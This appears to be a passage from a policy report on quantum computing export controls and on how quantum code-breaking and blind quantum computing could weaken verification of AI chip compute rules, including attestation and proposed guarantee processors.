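The gap is harmless while no quantum computer can break encryption. Once one can, remote access will be as useful to a spy agency as owning the machine, because the agency would need only to send a short public key and receive a short answer. A rule for that situation would need its own measure, and could cover machines with at least a thousand logical qubits that can run tens of millions of Toffoli gates, roughly what Google estimates an attack on elliptic-curve keys would take. None of the machines on developers' roadmaps for 2028 had arrived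 when the November rule took effect, so the bureau has time to write a rule for remote access.

### Controls in allied countries and in China

Other countries restricted exports of quantum computers before the United States did. *Verdict*, citing Reuters, reports that the UK and other countries already had similar restrictions in September 2024. That summer, *New Scientist* had found that several governments, including those of the UK, France, Spain and Canada, were using the same 34-qubit limit, and that none would explain its scientific basis. In November 2025, an update to the EU's export control list extended such controls to all member states.

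Countries with equivalent rules can receive controlled items from the United States without individual licences, under an exception called Implemented Export Controls. Mondaq's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls On Quantum, Semiconductor And Additive Manufacturing Technologies* reports that the exception first applied generally to Italy and the UK, and for some items to Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Spain. Governments therefore have a reason to match the American rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to review trade among countries it trusts.

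China has controlled exports of quantum encryption equipment since 2021, but these devices protect messages rather than perform general computations. Its controls on raw materials matter more to the computing industry. It has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned shipments of both to the United States. Chipmakers use these materials, and some experimental qubits are made from germanium. In November 2025, China suspended the ban for about a year as part of a trade truce but kept the licence requirement.

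### Investment limits and the Entity List

American investors face a stricter rule on quantum computers than exporters do. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make certain critical components. The prohibition applies regardless of the number of qubits, whereas for AI models it depends on the model's purpose or training compute. It therefore covers a Chinese startup with a five-qubit prototype, even though an American company could sell such a machine abroad without a licence under 4A906.

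Congress wrote investment limits into law in December 2025 and extended them to more countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the new regulations. Capital is probably not the main constraint on Chinese quantum research, much of which takes place in state laboratories, but American investors can also bring contacts and commercial experience.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, even goods that would not otherwise require one. The bureau added several Chinese quantum organisations in 2021. In May 2024, it added another 22 over their work on quantum technology, including the University of Science and Technology of China, which builds the country's best-known quantum computers.

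An organisation on the list can get around it by buying through a subsidiary that isn't listed. In September 2025, the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change six weeks later, during the same trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it granted an extension.

### Arguments over tighter quantum controls

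Supporters of tighter controls point mainly to encryption. A government can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a large enough quantum computer. Delaying a rival's machine by a few years would reduce the value of the recordings and give companies more time to adopt quantum-resistant encryption. Philip George of the security company InfoSec Global Federal warns in CIO's *New quantum computing controls seek to advance efforts by the US* (2024) that a code-breaking machine arriving sooner than expected would harm this transition.

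Governments also restrict quantum computers because of their possible military uses. Large quantum computers might simulate new materials for weapons or aircraft, and some of the amplifiers and coolers they use are also useful in sensitive detectors. These uses are less certain than code-breaking, and most are further away. But governments find it easier to restrict a technology before it has many civilian customers, and in 2026 quantum computers still have few.

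The strongest objection to ending the general licence for foreign staff is that it could slow American laboratories more than Chinese ones. The bureau itself says that discoveries come from universities, companies and national laboratories around the world, and that the group that absorbs new ideas fastest has an advantage. It also says that skilled people are scarce, and that some already find jobs outside the United States more attractive because of its immigration policy.

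Controls can also create competitors. Chinese companies now make their own dilution refrigerators, the coolers that superconducting machines need, after years of buying them from Europe. In 2025, the University of Science and Technology of China presented Zuchongzhi 3.0, a 105-qubit chip with a two-qubit error of about 0.38%, close to Willow's. Export controls explain only part of this progress, because China was already investing heavily, but the chip shows that they have not kept Chinese researchers far behind the leading edge.

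Changing the error limit for machines with 34 to 99 qubits so that it covers machines like Helios would achieve little, since such a machine can't break any encryption in use and buyers can rent time on one instead. Tighter controls on components might delay rivals more, but only where China still lacks good suppliers of its own. The case for restricting foreign researchers is the weakest of the three, because the harm would be immediate.

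### How concentrated the two supply chains are

Export controls work best when only a few companies make an essential product and nobody else can copy it soon. AI chips come close to meeting these conditions because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can therefore hold back Chinese chipmaking by controlling a small number of products.

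Some parts of the quantum supply chain also have few suppliers. Bluefors, a Finnish company, is the leading maker of dilution refrigerators, which need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from tritium in nuclear weapons programmes. But trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines don't need these refrigerators. They depend on lasers, vacuum chambers and precise optics, which companies in several countries make for many other customers.

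| | AI chips | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading producers | One company makes nearly all the best chips | Dozens of developers, with several competing types of hardware |
| Hardest equipment to replace | ASML's lithography machines | Dilution refrigerators, for superconducting machines |
| Amount needed for the main concern | About 100,000 chips for a frontier training run | One large machine |
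| Main way around the controls | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | Domestic production, or a different type of qubit |

The quantity a buyer needs may matter as much as the number of suppliers. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 116,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, so chip controls can slow a rival even if smugglers get tens of thousands of chips through. A government that wants to break codes needs only one suitable quantum computer and may be willing to pay almost any price for it. Quantum controls could delay that machine, but they are much less likely to prevent it.

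### Whether AI is a further reason for quantum controls

James Sanders, an analyst at the research company TechInsights, told CIO that the 2024 rule is easiest to understand as an extension of the controls on AI chips. That is a fair description of the politics, since both sets of rules are meant to deny China advanced computing, but it is less accurate about the technology. The bureau justifies 4A906 by the sophistication of the machines and does not mention AI in explaining the entry, although it does in explaining a new control on transistor technology in the same rule.

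On present evidence, concerns about AI add almost nothing to the case for export controls on quantum computers. All the quantum computers planned for 2029 would together give a country less ordinary computing power than a single H100. Quantum simulations might one day supply useful training data for AI, but that would be a weak reason to restrict machines that chemists could use for many harmless purposes.

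AI affects how quickly the quantum rules could become outdated. If language models design even more efficient circuits, a smaller machine could break encryption. The bands for complete machines would probably not need to change, because they begin at 34 qubits and the smallest published design for such an attack needs about 10,000. But a future rule on remote access would have to base its limits on what a machine can run, and officials would need to lower those limits as circuits improved.

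## Quantum computing and the means of verifying compute rules

A quantum computer could weaken compute governance even if nobody used it for AI. Many plans for checking where chips are and what they run rely on digital signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include verification by the chips themselves, and three include licences that a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would enforce. These measures work only if nobody can fake a message from a chip or its maker.

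### How Shor's algorithm forges a signature

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key could be the number 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key would then be the exponent 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. To check the signature, anyone can raise 16 to the power 3 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

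A forger who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private exponent is 7, because multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Shor's algorithm could recover the private exponent for keys of the length used in practice, and a variant breaks elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA).

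### Attestation on Nvidia's GPUs

Attestation is how a chip proves what it is and which software it started with. Nvidia publishes few details of its system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how attestation works on the H100.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it checks the signature on its firmware. It then combines the secret key with hashes of the firmware (short fingerprints that change if the code changes) to produce an attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key.

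The customer's software checks a chain of five certificates leading to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with Nvidia's servers that all five are still valid. It then requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records with hashes of the firmware and settings, which the software compares with a signed list of correct values from Nvidia.

Firmware for the H100 and the newer Blackwell GPUs is signed using RSA with a 3,072-bit key, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. For attestation reports, Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists ECDSA with the 384-bit curve P-384. That page covers the switches that connect GPUs in GB200 systems, but the GPUs probably use the same kind of signature because they communicate through the same protocol, SPDM. Both keys are 50% longer than those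 in the usual attack estimates, so breaking either one would take roughly 3.4 times as many gates.

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Some proposals would check location by having a server at a known site send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. But the test fails if somebody else has the chip's private key, because a computer near the server could answer for a chip on another continent.

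### A proposed guarantee processor

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. It would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that either reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip. The processor could count the operations in a training run and sign a certificate that the run stayed below a limit. The developer could show this certificate to a regulator without revealing anything else about the model.

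The processor would also require signatures from enough of the parties named in advance, such as governments, before it accepted a change to the rules. Anyone who could forge signatures could therefore issue false certificates or replace the rules.

Petrie and Aarne want the processor's public-key cryptography to be "ideally quantum secure" but don't specify an algorithm. They cite zeroRISC's work on secure boot as an example. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest building on open chip-security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which rival governments could inspect for hidden weaknesses.

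### What a forger could do

A chip's certificate contains its public key, so a code-breaking quantum computer could work out the private key and let ordinary software impersonate the chip. At the speed Google assumes, this would take about an hour per P-384 key, or more than eleven years for 100,000 chips. Breaking one of the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates would be much quicker, because the forger could then create valid certificates for as many nonexistent chips as needed.

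A GPU owner who had the firmware key could install software that ignored a licence or misreported its own activity. Owners usually want to keep forged firmware out in ordinary cloud security, but an owner subject to a compute treaty may want to install it. The forgery would also leave no physical trace, so seals and scans of the chip would not detect it.

Old reports would also lose some value, because a forger could backdate new ones. Inspectors could guard against this by keeping their own dated copies.

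The risk to encrypted model weights is the only part of this problem that begins before the quantum computer exists. Developers usually encrypt a large file with AES, which quantum computers don't seriously threaten, and then protect the AES key with public-key encryption. As with recorded messages, a thief who copies the encrypted file and key today could recover the weights years later with a quantum computer. By the mid-2030s, a model from 2026 would probably have little commercial value, but it could still help someone study the developer's methods.

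For now, attackers have cheaper options than a quantum computer. Petrie and Aarne describe disturbing a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, which can make it accept unsigned firmware. Gu and colleagues found that some messages between the H100 and its host computer leave control information unencrypted. A company is also unlikely to own a code-breaking quantum computer. The threat is more serious for treaties, because the governments under inspection may be among the first to have one.

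### Chip lifetimes and official deadlines

NIST, the US standards agency, plans to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, according to a timeline reproduced in Doroz's *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and PQC*. NIST also plans to discourage weaker keys, such as RSA-2048, from 2030. Nvidia's keys are stronger, so only the 2035 date applies to them. The US National Security Agency requires national security systems to use only quantum-resistant firmware signatures by 2030.

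Most AI chips now in use will stop being useful for frontier development before 2035. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that this happens to a generation of chips 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If the successor launches in 2027, the older generation would reach that point around 2030 or 2031. Owners can keep using older chips for other work, and large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. A chip bought in 2026 and kept for six years would be retired in 2032, while one bought in 2030 would still be running in 2036.

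New verification hardware has a tighter timeline. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Even if work began in 2026, the new chips would take over between 2030 and 2034, around when a code-breaking quantum computer becomes plausible. A guarantee processor that used only RSA or ECDSA could therefore be out of date soon after it became widespread.

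### Building new signatures in before chips ship

NIST has already standardised two replacements for these signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which solve most of the problem if chipmakers include them from the start. The UEFI Forum's *UEFI PQC Webinar* (2026) sets out plans for using them in the software that starts most servers. NIST also standardised ML-KEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys that would protect newly encrypted weights.

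SLH-DSA relies only on hashes, and quantum computers have at best a modest advantage in attacking those. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer generates two secret numbers for each bit of the message and publishes the hashes of all of them. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published list, but nobody can work backwards from the hashes to the numbers that remain secret. Each set of numbers is safe for only one message, so practical schemes combine many sets.

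*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) recommends hash-based signatures for secure boot, partly because devices can check them quickly. ML-DSA is better suited to attestation reports, which a chip may have to sign often. An ML-DSA signature takes up several thousand bytes, compared with 96 for P-384, but this makes no practical difference to an AI server.

Adding a new algorithm after manufacture is harder. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* describes a design for its BlueField network processors in which permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of firmware, accepting a public key only if its hash matches one stored in the chip's fuses. An update could let later firmware sign reports with ML-DSA, but the permanent code would still accept a forged signature made with the old algorithm, so a forger could replace the updated firmware.

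Nvidia has begun adopting post-quantum cryptography in its network hardware. The manual for its ConnectX-9 network card describes a secure boot process that combines post-quantum and traditional cryptography. If the card requires both signatures, a forger has to break both. But attestation on the same card uses SPDM version 1.1, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. That version dates from 2020, four years before NIST published its post-quantum standards. Nvidia (2025) lists P-384 as the signature algorithm for the previous edition of the system.

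AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project, whose second version includes circuits for ML-DSA. Chipmakers can use this design, but their current AI chips may not contain it.

Governments could require post-quantum signatures in any chip that has to prove compliance with a treaty or export licence. For older chips, they would have to rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on a signature. Koopmanschap and Barten list several sources of such evidence, including cameras, power measurements and rerunning part of a declared training job.

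### How a customer can hide a quantum computation

Blind quantum computing creates a different problem, because it lets a customer use a remote quantum computer without revealing the input, output or computation to the provider. In the usual method, explained in *Optimizing Resource Costs* (2026), the computation begins with a large grid of entangled qubits, which the provider measures one at a time. The angle of each measurement determines what the computation does, so the customer hides the angles to keep the computation secret.

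Suppose the customer wants a measurement at 45 degrees. The customer remotely prepares the qubit with a secret rotation of 90 degrees, then asks the provider to measure at 135 degrees. If the secret rotation had been 270 degrees, the request would have been for 315 degrees. All possible rotations are equally likely, so the request reveals nothing about the true angle. The customer also reverses the meaning of some results at random, so the provider can't read the answer. The provider learns only an upper limit on the size of the computation.

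Experimenters have demonstrated blind quantum computing on a small scale with photons, trapped ions and solid-state qubits, according to *Blind quantum computing with different qudit resource state architectures* (2025). *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (2026) reports a demonstration on superconducting hardware and suggests that medium-sized computations may be possible with realistic near-term improvements.

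### The cost of blindness

In *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning*, Fleur, Propp and Feld (2026) designed a small experiment that recommends one of two options without revealing the user's preferences. The ordinary circuit needs six qubits. The blind version needs a grid six qubits wide and 125 long, so the user has to prepare 750 qubits remotely. The provider can reuse its hardware, so it needs only 12 qubits at a time, but it must perform 900 two-qubit gates. At the Helios computer's error rate of 0.079% per gate, about half the runs would contain at least one gate error.

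Even without errors, the user has to discard a quarter of the runs, and the rest give the better match only two-thirds of the time. An ordinary computer could make the same choice in a few operations.

Fleur and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the resources needed for larger tasks. The table gives the results of their formulas for a problem of size one million, ignoring constant factors. The quantum Fourier transform is the step that finds the repeating pattern in Shor's algorithm.

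| Task | Ordinary quantum version | Blind version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Fourier transform | 400 | 8,000 |
| Recommendation, with the data already loaded | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Recommendation, including loading the data | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 |

Blindness multiplies the resources needed by about 20 in each case, which could leave a large quantum speedup intact. But loading the data takes far more resources than blindness does, and a classical computer could simply compare the user's preferences with all one million items. Blindness could add more overhead to a quantum version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For an image divided into 16 patches with 16 numbers each, the circuit would need 32 qubits, and blindness could make it up to about 1,000 times longer. Fleur and colleagues say their results don't establish an advantage over classical ways of protecting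 privacy.

*Blind Quantum Computation with a Small Quantum Server* (2026) reduces the provider's hardware to one qubit for each T gate in the circuit, so long circuits still need many qubits. If each Toffoli gate takes four T gates, a blind version of Google's attack on elliptic-curve keys would need around 300 million logical qubits, compared with a little over a thousand for the ordinary attack.

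### What cloud providers would still know

Blind computing would interfere with any rule that relies on a cloud provider recognising a forbidden computation, such as an attack on encryption. It would interfere less with rules about who the customer is, because the provider would still know who was paying, how long the job ran and roughly how large it could be. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include "know your customer" checks for compute providers, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on the customer's identity and the amount of computing power.

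Customers can already hide their work on ordinary AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that keeps prompts, outputs and model weights hidden from the data centre's operator. Regulators who want providers to monitor AI workloads therefore already face this problem on chips that can train large models. Blind quantum computing is unlikely to add to it before the mid-2030s, because quantum computers would first have to become useful for AI and able to handle the extra overhead of blindness.

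If that changed, providers could refuse blind jobs above a certain size or accept them only from approved customers. They could enforce such a limit without seeing the computation, because they control how many qubits and how much time each customer gets.
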